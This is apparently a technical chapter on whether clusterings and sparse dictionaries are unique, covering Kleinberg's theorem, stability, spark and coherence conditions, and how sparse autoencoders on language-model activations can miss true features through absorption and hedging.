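Another reply is to fix $k$ in advance and weaken richness to require only that every partition into $k$ clusters be reachable. In *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2012), Zadeh and Ben-David showed that the conditions are then compatible, and that adding further properties leaves single linkage as the only method that satisfies them all. The theorem singles out a method, and only for someone who wants those properties. Someone who wants compact clusters with a typical member at the centre has good reason to prefer k-means, even though it violates consistency.

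A clustering function can also return a tree of nested clusters, which removes the need to choose between coarse and fine partitions. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton et al., 2026) proves that uncountably many methods of this kind satisfy versions of Kleinberg's three conditions and do not depend on how the points are labeled. These methods can disagree a great deal, and none produces a tree that contains the clusters of all the others. However, any finite collection of them agrees on sufficiently well-separated clusters.

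In the toy data with $a > b$, single linkage gives a tree with all the pictures at the top, red and blue below, and the four kinds of picture at the bottom. This resolves the conflict between $k = 2$ and $k = 4$, but not the one between colour and shape. The clusters "red" and "square" overlap without either containing the other, so they cannot both appear in one tree.

Kleinberg's theorem matters little for clustering with a chosen $k$. A method that is given the number of clusters can't reasonably be required to satisfy richness, and single linkage shows that the other two conditions can then hold. The theorem also concerns how a rule behaves across all possible distances, so a particular data set can still have one obvious clustering. It is not a result about ties, because a clustering function returns exactly one partition for each set of distances. The theorem does rule out a procedure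 that chooses $k$ from the distances alone and satisfies all three conditions, but this matters less because there are good reasons to reject consistency in its original form. The ambiguity in the toy data comes from the scale of the axes and the choice of $k$, and does not depend on the theorem.

### What stability measures

Many analysts choose the number of clusters, $k$, by stability. They cluster several random samples from the same source and prefer the $k$ for which the results agree best. They reason that a wrong $k$ should give varying results, because the method has to split true clusters at random if $k$ is too large and merge them at random if $k$ is too small.

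Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), tested this reasoning mathematically. They measure the distance between two clusterings, $d_P$, as the probability that two randomly drawn points share a cluster in one and not in the other. For an algorithm $A$ and two independent samples $S_1$ and $S_2$ of $m$ points each, the instability is

$$\mathbb{E}\; d_P\big(A(S_1), A(S_2)\big)$$

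and the algorithm is stable if this tends to zero as $m$ grows. They consider algorithms that minimise an objective and whose solutions approach the lowest possible cost as samples grow. If the objective has a unique minimum on the full distribution, large samples all lead to nearly the same solution, and the algorithm is stable. If there are several minima and a symmetry of the data exchanges them, small accidents of sampling decide which one wins, and the algorithm is unstable. A year later, Ben-David, Pál and Simon, in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, completed the analysis for k-means by characterising stability in terms of the number of optimal solutions.

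Neither condition depends on whether the clusters are correct. Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters, but for every $k$ the unique k-means solution cuts the interval into $k$ equal parts, so every $k$ is stable. Ben-David and colleagues also consider points spread evenly over two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With $k = 3$, k-means has to split one of the intervals. The centroids 2, 13 and 15 give the same k-means error as 1, 3 and 14, so the result is unstable, as expected from the usual reasoning. But if the second interval contains slightly more of the points, splitting it becomes the unique best solution, and $k = 3$ is stable even though it is no more correct than before.

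The toy data behave in the same way. If $a = b$, half of all large samples are split by colour and half by shape. Two random pictures have a one-half chance of being together under one split and apart under the other, so the instability is one quarter. If $a$ is one per cent larger than $b$, large enough samples are always split by colour, and if $b$ is one per cent larger, they are always split by shape. Both results are perfectly stable, although the network has the same two features in each case. When $a$ and $b$ differ, $k = 3$ is unstable because of its tie, but $k = 2$ and $k = 4$ are both stable, so stability cannot be used to choose between the colours and the composed features.

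These statements are about very large samples, and stability might be more informative in smaller ones. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found partial support for this idea: a clustering is stable if few points lie near the boundaries between the clusters of the best solution. But a stable clustering may still have boundaries that run through dense regions. They also concluded that no guarantee can relate the stability seen in a finite sample to its true value without strong assumptions about the distribution.

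Runs that differ only in the random seed use the same data, so they can disagree because of local optima as well as ties. As with principal component analysis, agreement between runs is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Correct for a purpose, or true of the source

One response is that whether a clustering is correct depends on its use. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue that nobody can evaluate a clustering algorithm without knowing why the user wants clusters and what they will do with them. Hennig develops this view in detail. If someone wants to show one representative image for each group in a picture database, each image should be close to its group's centre, and the k-means solution is correct almost by definition. A biologist who wants to delimit species needs a different method, because k-means penalises large distances within a cluster and is likely to split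 a species that varies widely in size and range.

Even on this view, some partitions serve a given purpose better than others, and which ones do depends on the data. Hennig distinguishes constructive aims, such as dividing customers into convenient market segments, from realist aims, such as finding species. A researcher who clusters a language model's activations to learn what the model represents has a realist aim, so a partition needs to be more than convenient.

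Realist aims require an assumption about how the real groups show up in the data. Sex is a real distinction between people, as Hennig notes, but if men and women answer an attitude survey in much the same way, no clustering of the answers will find it. Conversely, *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) warns that nothing guarantees that a computed clustering corresponds to meaningful categories. Tests on data with known classes give limited reassurance, since the known classes may not be the only real ones.

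The most common way to make the assumption explicit is a mixture model. It supposes that each data point comes from one of $k$ hidden sources, with density

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, f_{\theta_j}(x)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of points from source $j$ and $\theta_j$ describes the shape and position of that source's distribution. The true cluster of a point is then the source that produced it. Mixtures of Gaussians are identifiable up to relabelling, so with unlimited data the number of sources and their parameters have a single correct answer.

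However, the sources are identifiable only because of the shape assumed for them. If they could have any shape, the data would not determine them. For example, a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 can be split into uniform distributions on the two halves of the interval, or into one on the first third and one on the rest.

Hennig also points out that a mixture component need not look like a cluster. Two equally common Gaussians with the same standard deviation form a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and in many applications splitting that peak would be a mistake. Real data also never follow the model exactly, which Hennig raises as a second difficulty. If a distribution differs very slightly from a mixture of $k$ Gaussians, its best approximation may be a mixture with many more components. Assuming a mixture model therefore makes the answer unique,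 but a tiny change in the distribution can still greatly change the supposed true clusters, which violates Hadamard's continuity condition.

Adding a little Gaussian noise to the four toy activations makes the mixture model exactly right, because the data then come from four Gaussians centred on $(\pm a, \pm b)$. With enough data, the model identifies all four, whichever of $a$ and $b$ is larger, and there is no tie when they are equal. The clusters are unique, and they are real in that each corresponds to one kind of picture. But they are the composed features, whereas the network stores colour and shape separately. The evidence for the factored features is that the four centres form a rectangle, and the mixture model treats the centres' positions as unrelated.

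## When does sparsity make a dictionary unique?

Sparsity rules out most of the dictionaries that fit a given set of activations. Suppose $X = DZ$, where each code in $Z$ has few nonzero entries. For any invertible matrix $A$, the dictionary $DA$ fits $X$ equally well with codes $A^{-1}Z$, but these codes are usually dense, and a limit of $k$ active atoms per code then excludes $DA$. Researchers in signal processing have found conditions under which this limit excludes every other dictionary except those that differ from $D$ only in the order and scale of their atoms. They began with the easier problem of finding the codes when the dictionary is known.

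### Codes for a known dictionary

The atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ gave the activation $(2, 1)$ two codes, each with two active atoms, so a limit of two active atoms does not rule out either one. The ambiguity arises because the atoms are linearly dependent: $(1, 0) + (0, 1) - (1, 1) = 0$. Adding any multiple of this combination to a code leaves the activation unchanged.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, which is 3 in this example. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review Donoho and Elad's uniqueness theorem, which has a short proof. Suppose that $z$ and $z'$ are different codes for the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so the nonzero entries of $z - z'$ pick out a dependent set of atoms, and

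$$\text{spark}(D) \le \lVert z - z' \rVert_0 \le \lVert z \rVert_0 + \lVert z' \rVert_0$$

If both codes have at most $k$ active atoms, the right-hand side is at most $2k$, so a spark above $2k$ makes every $k$-sparse code unique. The converse also holds, because if some set of $2k$ or fewer atoms is linearly dependent, a weighted sum of those atoms equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of that equation gives one activation with two $k$-sparse codes.

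Any $N + 1$ vectors in $N$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions has a spark of at most $N + 1$. Random directions reach this maximum with probability one. At the other extreme, Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary whose atoms all lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. They prove that for any encoder that uses all these atoms, there is another that is equally accurate but activates different atoms on some inputs. Their dictionary is artificial, but the result proves that two SAEs with identical dictionaries could detect different features in the same input.

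### Coherence and restricted isometry

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is hopeless in general. Checking that no 80 atoms out of 4,096 are dependent would mean testing about $10^{170}$ sets. Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. For atoms $d_1, \dots, d_K$ of length one, it is the largest overlap between any two of them:

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

Coherence gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose that $p$ atoms, weighted by nonzero coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_p$, sum to zero, and that $c_1$ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with $d_1$ gives

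$$|c_1| = \Big| \sum_{j=2}^{p} c_j \, (d_1 \cdot d_j) \Big| \le (p - 1)\,\mu\,|c_1|$$

so $p$ is at least $1 + 1/\mu$. Every $k$-sparse code is therefore unique if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Under the same condition, two practical algorithms are guaranteed to find the sparsest code. One adds atoms one at a time, and the other minimises the L1 norm. For arbitrary dictionaries, finding the sparsest code is NP-hard.

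However, coherence cannot be very small when there are many more atoms than dimensions. The Welch bound states that

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{K - N}{N(K - 1)}}$$

A dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has a coherence $\mu$ of at least 0.0325, so the coherence guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs of this size with 40 active atoms, on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. A guarantee for 40 would require $\mu$ below $1/79$, which is impossible for 4,096 atoms in fewer than 2,474 dimensions.

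In most dictionaries, the largest overlap between atoms, $\mu$, is above the Welch bound. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, it is typically about 0.19, so the guarantee covers only codes with up to three active atoms. Many SAE dictionaries contain nearly opposite atoms, which puts $\mu$ close to 1 and limits the guarantee to codes with a single active atom.

Codes with 40 active atoms may still be unique. The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it treats every pair of atoms as if it overlapped as much as the worst pair. The random dictionary for which this condition guarantees uniqueness only up to three active atoms has a spark of 769 with probability one, so all its exact codes with up to 384 active atoms are unique.

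Exact uniqueness may be of little use with noisy data, though. For example, two atoms of length one that are one degree apart are linearly independent, so the coefficients 1 and 1 give a different activation from the coefficients 2 and 0. But the activations differ by only 0.017, less than one per cent of their length, and noise of that size can change which code is recovered. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, accept that sparse codes are unstable in general, but prove that they are stable if they are sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

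The restricted isometry property describes this kind of structure. A dictionary has the property of order $m$, with distortion $\delta$, if

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most $m$ active atoms. In other words, any $m$ atoms are close to perpendicular. Suppose that this holds for $m = 2k$ with $\delta < 1$, and that two $k$-sparse codes both rebuild an activation to within a distance $\epsilon$. Their reconstructions are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so

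$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \delta}}$$

With no error, the codes are identical, and with a small error they are close unless $\delta$ is near 1. For the two atoms one degree apart, $\delta$ is at least 0.9998, so the bound on the difference between the codes is about 160 times the error.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the standard recovery theorem. If a dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order $2k$ with $\delta < 1/\sqrt{2}$, minimising the L1 norm recovers every $k$-sparse code exactly. Suitably scaled random dictionaries are very likely to meet this condition once $N$ exceeds a constant times $k \log(K/k)$. For $K = 4{,}096$ atoms and $k = 40$, $k \log(K/k)$ is about 185, well below $N = 768$, but the constant is unspecified, so this does not settle the case. Checking the property directly is as impractical as computing the spark,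 so Nelson and colleagues use a weaker version that covers only the combinations of atoms that an SAE activates.

### When the dictionary is unknown

When the dictionary is unknown, the variety of the codes matters as much as their sparsity. Suppose a layer has three dimensions and three features with linearly independent directions, and each input has exactly two of the features. Activations that combine the first and second features lie in one plane, and those that combine the first and third lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the first feature's direction. The other two directions can be found in the same way, because each feature occurs with both of the others.

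The data must also contain at least three different mixtures of each pair of features. Any two activations lie in a common plane through the origin, but three unrelated activations almost never do, so a third mixture in the same plane is evidence that the plane belongs to a pair of features. With $k$ active atoms, the planes become $k$-dimensional subspaces, and the data must contain at least $k + 1$ mixtures of each combination of atoms.

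*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proves that the activations determine both the dictionary and the codes, up to order and scale, under certain conditions. The dictionary's spark must exceed $2k$, every code must have exactly $k$ active atoms, and each of the $\binom{K}{k}$ possible combinations of atoms must occur in at least $k + 1$ codes. In addition, any $k + 1$ codes with the same active atoms must span $k$ dimensions, and any $k + 1$ codes with different active atoms must span $k + 1$.

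That theorem places the same restrictions on any rival dictionary and its codes. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removes those restrictions. Only the true dictionary needs a spark above $2k$, and the rival can be any dictionary with $K$ atoms and $k$-sparse codes. If the strengths of the active features are random, $k + 1$ activations from each combination of features are enough with probability one. Under these conditions, any method that reconstructs the activations exactly with $K$ atoms and $k$-sparse codes has found the true dictionary.

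These theorems require an enormous number of activations. There are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096, so the theorem requires about $10^{98}$ activations. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million. The number needed in practice may be much lower, since Hillar and Sommer report computer experiments in which far less data was enough. They leave open how much the bounds can be improved.

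They also describe an experiment on photographs that resembles superposition. They used a random matrix to compress small image patches to half as many dimensions, then ran a sparse-coding algorithm to learn a dictionary for the compressed data. The dictionary's atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. How meaningful the atoms look is therefore a poor test of whether a dictionary is right.

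*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) requires far fewer activations because it makes much stronger assumptions. The dictionary has as many atoms as there are dimensions, $N$, which excludes superposition. Each coefficient is nonzero with a small probability $\theta$, independently of the others, and its value is random and symmetric around zero. A constant times $N \log N$ activations then determine the dictionary with high probability. For 768 dimensions, $N \log N$ is about 5,100. When $\theta$ is near $1/N$, no method could succeed with far fewer activations, because every atom has to appear at least once.

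The proof works with one feature at a time, using its coefficients across all the activations. Each feature's coefficient is nonzero on a fraction $\theta$ of the activations, while a mixture of two features' coefficients is nonzero on a fraction of about $2\theta - \theta^2$, which is almost twice as many if $\theta$ is small. The unmixed coefficients are therefore the sparsest that any dictionary can produce.

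A unique dictionary can still be hard to find. Spielman and colleagues give an efficient algorithm, but it is guaranteed to work only with at most about $\sqrt{N}$ active atoms and a number of activations that grows slightly faster than $N^2$. SAEs have no such guarantee. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 100,000 synthetic activations generated from random dictionaries of 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, with five atoms active per activation. The atoms learned by standard SAEs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true ones. Another SAE design reached less than a third of the error on the same data, so the standard SAEs had not found the best solution, and ambiguity in the data is not the whole explanation.

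### Sparse coding of colour and shape

In the colour-and-shape network with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the factored dictionary has the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A composed dictionary also needs only two atoms, because a blue circle is the negative of a red square and a blue square is the negative of a red circle.

| Picture | Activation | Factored code, atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Composed code, atoms (2, 1) and (2, −1) |
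|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Red circle | (2, −1) | 2, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Blue square | (−2, 1) | −2, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Blue circle | (−2, −1) | −2, −1 | −1, 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, but the composed one uses half as many active atoms. This is also true when coefficients cannot be negative, as in ReLU and TopK SAEs, where each dictionary needs four atoms and the factored codes still use two active atoms while the composed codes use one. An L1 penalty also favours the composed features. With atoms of length one, the L1 norm is $a + b = 3$ for a factored code and $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \approx 2.24$ for a composed code. The composed norm is smaller for all positive $a$ and $b$.

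If the analyst sets $k = 1$, the composed dictionary is the only solution with two atoms, but it is not the network's own set of features. Hillar and Sommer prove that one activation per atom is enough for uniqueness when $k = 1$, and here the activations for a red square and a red circle fix the two directions. With $k = 2$, the sparsity limit excludes none of the rival pairs of atoms.

The factored features do not meet the condition that features co-occur in varied combinations. Colour and shape are both active on every picture, so all the activations lie in a single plane, and there is no second plane to intersect it with. The argument of Spielman and colleagues fails for the same reason. The coefficients $s$ and $t$ are never zero, so $\theta = 1$, but the mixture $s + t$ is zero on half the pictures, which makes it sparser than either coefficient.

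A more recent condition leads to the same conclusion. *BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Hu and Huang for dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions. Suppose we scale each feature's coefficient so that its average absolute value is 1, and mix the features with weights $v$. The true dictionary is the unique solution of a certain optimisation problem if every mixture of two or more features has an average absolute value greater than the length of $v$. Colour and shape fail this condition because the mixture $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$ has weights of length 1 but an average absolute value of only 0.71. The composed features meet it, with an average of 1.41 for the corresponding mixture, so they would be the unique solution.

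More variety in the data can make the factored features identifiable, but only some kinds of variety do. Suppose the layer gains a third dimension for texture, $+c$ or $-c$, and each picture shows exactly two of the three attributes, with every pair occurring. The three atoms $(a, b, 0)$, $(a, 0, c)$ and $(0, b, c)$ can still rebuild all twelve activations with at most two active atoms each. For example, $(0, b, -c)$ is the first atom minus the second. These atoms need only 1.5 active atoms on average, compared with 2 for the true dictionary. They can do this because each pair of attributes produces only two distinct mixtures, ignoring overall sign. If the strengths of the attributes varied at random, nine pictures, three for each pair, would determine the true directions with probability one.

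Pictures with a single attribute, such as a plain patch of colour, would also help in the original two-dimensional layer. If they make up a fraction $q$ of the data, the factored dictionary uses $2 - q$ active atoms on average and the composed dictionary uses $1 + q$. The factored dictionary is sparser if more than half the pictures have only one attribute. However, this comparison limits each dictionary to two atoms. A dictionary with four could have one for colour, one for shape and two for the combinations, and would never need more than one active atom.

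### Conditions that real activations are likely to break

Levine points out that network activations violate the classical assumptions because features co-occur, and lists correlated features as an open problem. The theorems give only sufficient conditions, so a dictionary may still be unique when their assumptions fail. But some correlations do make the dictionary ambiguous. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, the activations contain only their sum, and any pair of directions that can produce this sum fits equally well.

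The spark condition does not exclude two inseparable features. Wang and colleagues cite a result that an SAE with exactly $k$-sparse codes and no reconstruction error has a spark above $2k$, and conclude that its features are unique up to order and scale. A large spark makes the codes unique for a given dictionary, but it does not rule out other dictionaries. Their own uniqueness theorem also assumes only a large spark and sparse, non-negative codes, and two inseparable features can satisfy those assumptions.

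Many combinations of features never occur. A sentence is rarely in both French and German, so the data may contain no inputs with both features. Other features are dense, meaning they are active on most inputs, as colour and shape are in the toy network. Sparsity does little to separate dense features from one another and can favour mixtures of them.

Reconstruction error is another obstacle. On activations scaled to length one, the standard TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues left an average squared error of 0.166, or a distance of about 0.41. Even with perfectly isometric atoms ($\delta = 0$), the bound above would allow two codes with this error to differ by 0.81, almost the length of the codes. Levine notes that the classical uniqueness results extend to noisy data, but this error is too large to treat as a small perturbation. Some of the error may also come from structure that no sparse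 sum of fixed directions can express.

Sparsity can fail to make a dictionary unique when the structure it represents is curved. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as covering a curved surface with flat patches. Suppose that a feature's values are spread evenly around a circle, and that an SAE covers the circle with evenly spaced atoms, one active at a time. Rotating all the atoms by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged. Infinitely many dictionaries are therefore equally sparse and equally accurate, and no dictionary's atoms are more real than another's.

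## Why can a sparse autoencoder fit well and still miss the true features?

Even if a layer's activations are exactly sparse sums of fixed feature directions, without noise or curved structure, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss those directions in three ways. Several solutions may tie for the lowest loss, a wrong solution may have the lowest loss, or training may stop before it reaches the lowest loss. On synthetic data, researchers know the true dictionary and can compare its loss with the trained SAE's. Equal losses indicate a tie. If the trained SAE's loss is lower, the objective favours the wrong features. If it is higher, training has stopped short, and this is the only case in which better optimisation can help.

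### Ties between true and false dictionaries

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study features so rare that two almost never occur together. Each feature then contributes separately to the reconstruction error. With $M$ feature directions $w_j$, and without offsets or an L1 penalty, the loss is approximately

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} m_j \,\lVert w_j - D\,\sigma(W w_j) \rVert^2$$

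where $m_j$ is the probability that feature $j$ occurs alone, multiplied by its average squared strength. This loss is zero if and only if $w_j = D\,\sigma(Ww_j)$ for every feature. An SAE with at least $M$ latents can come close to zero by using the true directions in both its encoder and its dictionary. But the condition concerns only the sum of the active atoms, not the individual atoms. Tang and colleagues point out that if latents outnumber features, the equations have several solutions, some of which contain no true feature.

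Suppose a ReLU SAE has to reconstruct activations built from three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Three latents along the true directions reconstruct every isolated feature exactly, because each direction has a negative dot product with the other two, which ReLU sets to zero. With a fourth latent, the SAE can instead reconstruct every activation exactly by using any two perpendicular axes, with one latent for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half. For most orientations of these axes, no latent points along a feature direction.

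This tie depends on a loose sparsity rule. To represent an isolated feature, the true dictionary needs one active latent and the perpendicular axes usually need two. A limit of one active latent would exclude the axes, because each feature would have to be a multiple of a single atom. An L1 penalty would also favour the true dictionary. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem avoids such ties by limiting the alternative dictionary to the true number of atoms, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

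Tang and colleagues also demonstrate the problem with four known features. Their trained model has a loss near zero, but none of its encoder directions or atoms match any of the features. This shows that training can end in a false solution, but not how often it does. On their larger benchmark, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and 16,000 latents, a TopK SAE found 85 per cent of the features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, while a ReLU SAE found none. The benchmark results don't test the theory directly, because the approximation requires each feature to be present on at most one input in a thousand, and the benchmark's features can be present on as many as one in a hundred.

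Even when the dictionary is fixed, different combinations of its atoms can reconstruct an activation equally well. Nelson and colleagues constructed an artificial dictionary with two sets of atoms that span the same $k$-dimensional subspace. If $k = 2$, for example, the atoms could be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and unit vectors along $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. The activation $(4, 5)$ is then 4 times the first atom plus 5 times the second, and also about 2.24 times the third plus 4.47 times the fourth. The proof rewrites any encoder's reconstructions using either set, which leaves the error unchanged.

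The theorem has a narrow scope. With $k = 40$, such a dictionary could fit a 768-dimensional layer well only if nearly all the activations lay close to a 40-dimensional subspace. Some of the alternative codes also need negative coefficients, which ReLU and TopK SAEs do not allow.

### Absorption and hedging

Sparsity favours the true dictionary in the example with three directions, but it can favour a false one when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that represents both the word "short" and the property of starting with S. Every occurrence of "short" has both features, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the atom for "short" and keeping the "starts with S" latent off for that word. They call it feature absorption when a latent for a general feature fails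 to activate on some inputs that have the feature because a more specific latent supplies its direction instead.

When two perpendicular features of strength 1 are both present, the true code has two active latents and an L1 norm of 2. The absorbed code has one active latent, whose atom points along the sum of the two directions, and an L1 norm of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so the absorbed code has the lower loss. Sparse coding learned "red square" instead of separate features for colour and shape for the same reason.

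Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in an SAE with four latents, trained on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only when another did, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and still recovered the two unrelated features.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent in a public SAE responds to most words that start with S but not to "short". A latent for "short" activates instead, about five times as strongly, and its atom contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this latent's contribution strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but this effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" component from the atom. They found absorption in every language-model SAE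 they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure relies on a supervised probe and on thresholds chosen by inspection, so the exact rates are less certain than the fact that absorption occurs.

An SAE can also miss the true features if it is too narrow to give each one its own latent. When features are correlated, such an SAE can get a lower reconstruction error by mixing part of a feature that has no latent into another feature's latent than by representing some features accurately and ignoring the rest. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe this mixing and call it feature hedging.

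Their simplest example has one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. The general feature occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs and together with the specific feature on another 10 per cent. If the atom has length one and also serves as the encoder, the best atom $(u_1, u_2)$ maximises

$$0.3\,u_1^2 + 0.1\,(u_1 + u_2)^2$$

The solution is about 17 degrees from the general feature, towards the specific one. Its average squared error is 0.070, compared with 0.100 for the true direction. This minimum is unique apart from the atom's sign, so restarting training will not recover the true direction. Chanin and colleagues report that a stronger L1 penalty doesn't either. When the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent includes a negative component of the ignored feature.

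| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | One feature implies another | Features are correlated and there are too few latents |
| What the SAE gains | A sparser code | A lower reconstruction error |
| Effect on the latent for a general feature | It stays off on some inputs that have the feature | Its encoder and atom both contain part of another feature |
| Effect of more latents | Worse | Better |

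To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old atoms contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old atoms should change along the directions of the new ones. They changed more along those directions than along random ones, especially in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, though even SAEs with 65,536 latents showed some hedging. The test is indirect, but it suggests that making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption would increase hedging.

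### The wrong number of active latents

Hedging can also occur in an SAE that has a latent for every feature, if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five perpendicular features, an average of two of which were active at a time. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE limited to an average of two active latents learned all five features. They then started a second SAE at the true solution but lowered the limit to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, so the error was not a failure to find it. The latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the feature correlated with them.

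A larger experiment, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and 11 active on average, measured how much an SAE can reduce its error by learning the wrong directions. When only five latents could be active, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. Part of this gap may come from the offsets, which the researchers fixed at zero in the true-direction SAE but trained in the other. When only one or two latents could be active, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true-direction SAE, although the directions they learned bore little resemblance to the features.

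Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against the number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that when too few latents are allowed to be active, this plot would lead researchers to reject a perfect SAE. Allowing too many also produces mixed features, because a looser limit rules out fewer of the rival dictionaries, though many latents in their experiment remained correct.

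The correct number of active latents for a language model's SAE is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for it by measuring how strongly the atoms overlap with arbitrary activations, since an atom that mixes many features will overlap with more inputs. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply when the SAE was limited to fewer than about 200 active latents. SAEs near that limit were also the best at predicting labelled properties from a few latents. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, which may be too few. But one number may not suit every latent, and good prediction does not prove that the atoms are the true directions.

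### What the encoder can represent

An SAE also has to compute its code in one pass, so it can't produce some codes that a slower search would find. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines when the code equals the true feature values, which is a stricter requirement than finding the right directions. The paper studies SAEs that have no offsets and use the transpose of the dictionary as their encoder matrix.

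In one example, three feature directions are 120 degrees apart, and the features have values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with exactly the right directions returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the features. Some of this loss is unavoidable because equal amounts of the three features cancel. Subtracting 0.3 from each value gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which produce the same activation. These values keep the second feature and reconstruct the activation exactly, while the SAE's values leave an error of about 0.17. A better method could therefore find the second feature from the same activation and directions.

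A ReLU SAE with four latents can reconstruct every activation without error by using the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes. When several features are active, these axes have a lower loss than the true directions. The true directions therefore cannot be an optimal solution for this SAE, although Cui and colleagues state that they still are for regular arrangements like this one, even with extra latents.

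One paper proves that recovery is possible in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature, and the true directions are then an optimal solution. It also states that this solution is unique if the sparse autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are features. However, other solutions can fit equally well unless the number of latents active at once is limited. For example, if the four true features point in opposite directions along two perpendicular axes, four ReLU latents arranged the same way along rotated axes fit just as well.

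Both results also assume that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. At most $2N$ directions in $N$ dimensions can meet this condition, which is 1,536 for a layer with 768 dimensions. Language-model SAEs commonly have dozens of active latents and far larger dictionaries, so these guarantees are unlikely to apply to them.

On noiseless synthetic data, Nelson and colleagues reduced the average squared error from 0.318 to 0.001 by letting the encoder refine its code over five steps. The usual encoder can therefore fail to find an almost exact sparse code even when the data have one.

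Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, examine the region of activation space in which each SAE latent is active. For a ReLU latent, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of a JumpReLU latent, which also sets positive values below a learned threshold to zero. A single latent of either type can therefore detect a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK latent is active when its value is among the $k$ largest, so its region depends on the other latents and consists of cones extending from the origin. TopK SAEs can detect concepts that differ in angle, but they use the same number of latents for every concept.

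Here "concept" means a group of activations, which may fill several dimensions rather than lie along a single feature direction. In one experiment, Hindupur and colleagues placed clusters at different distances from the origin in a plane, so that no straight line separated the nearer clusters from the rest. They measured how well each latent detected a cluster using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one.

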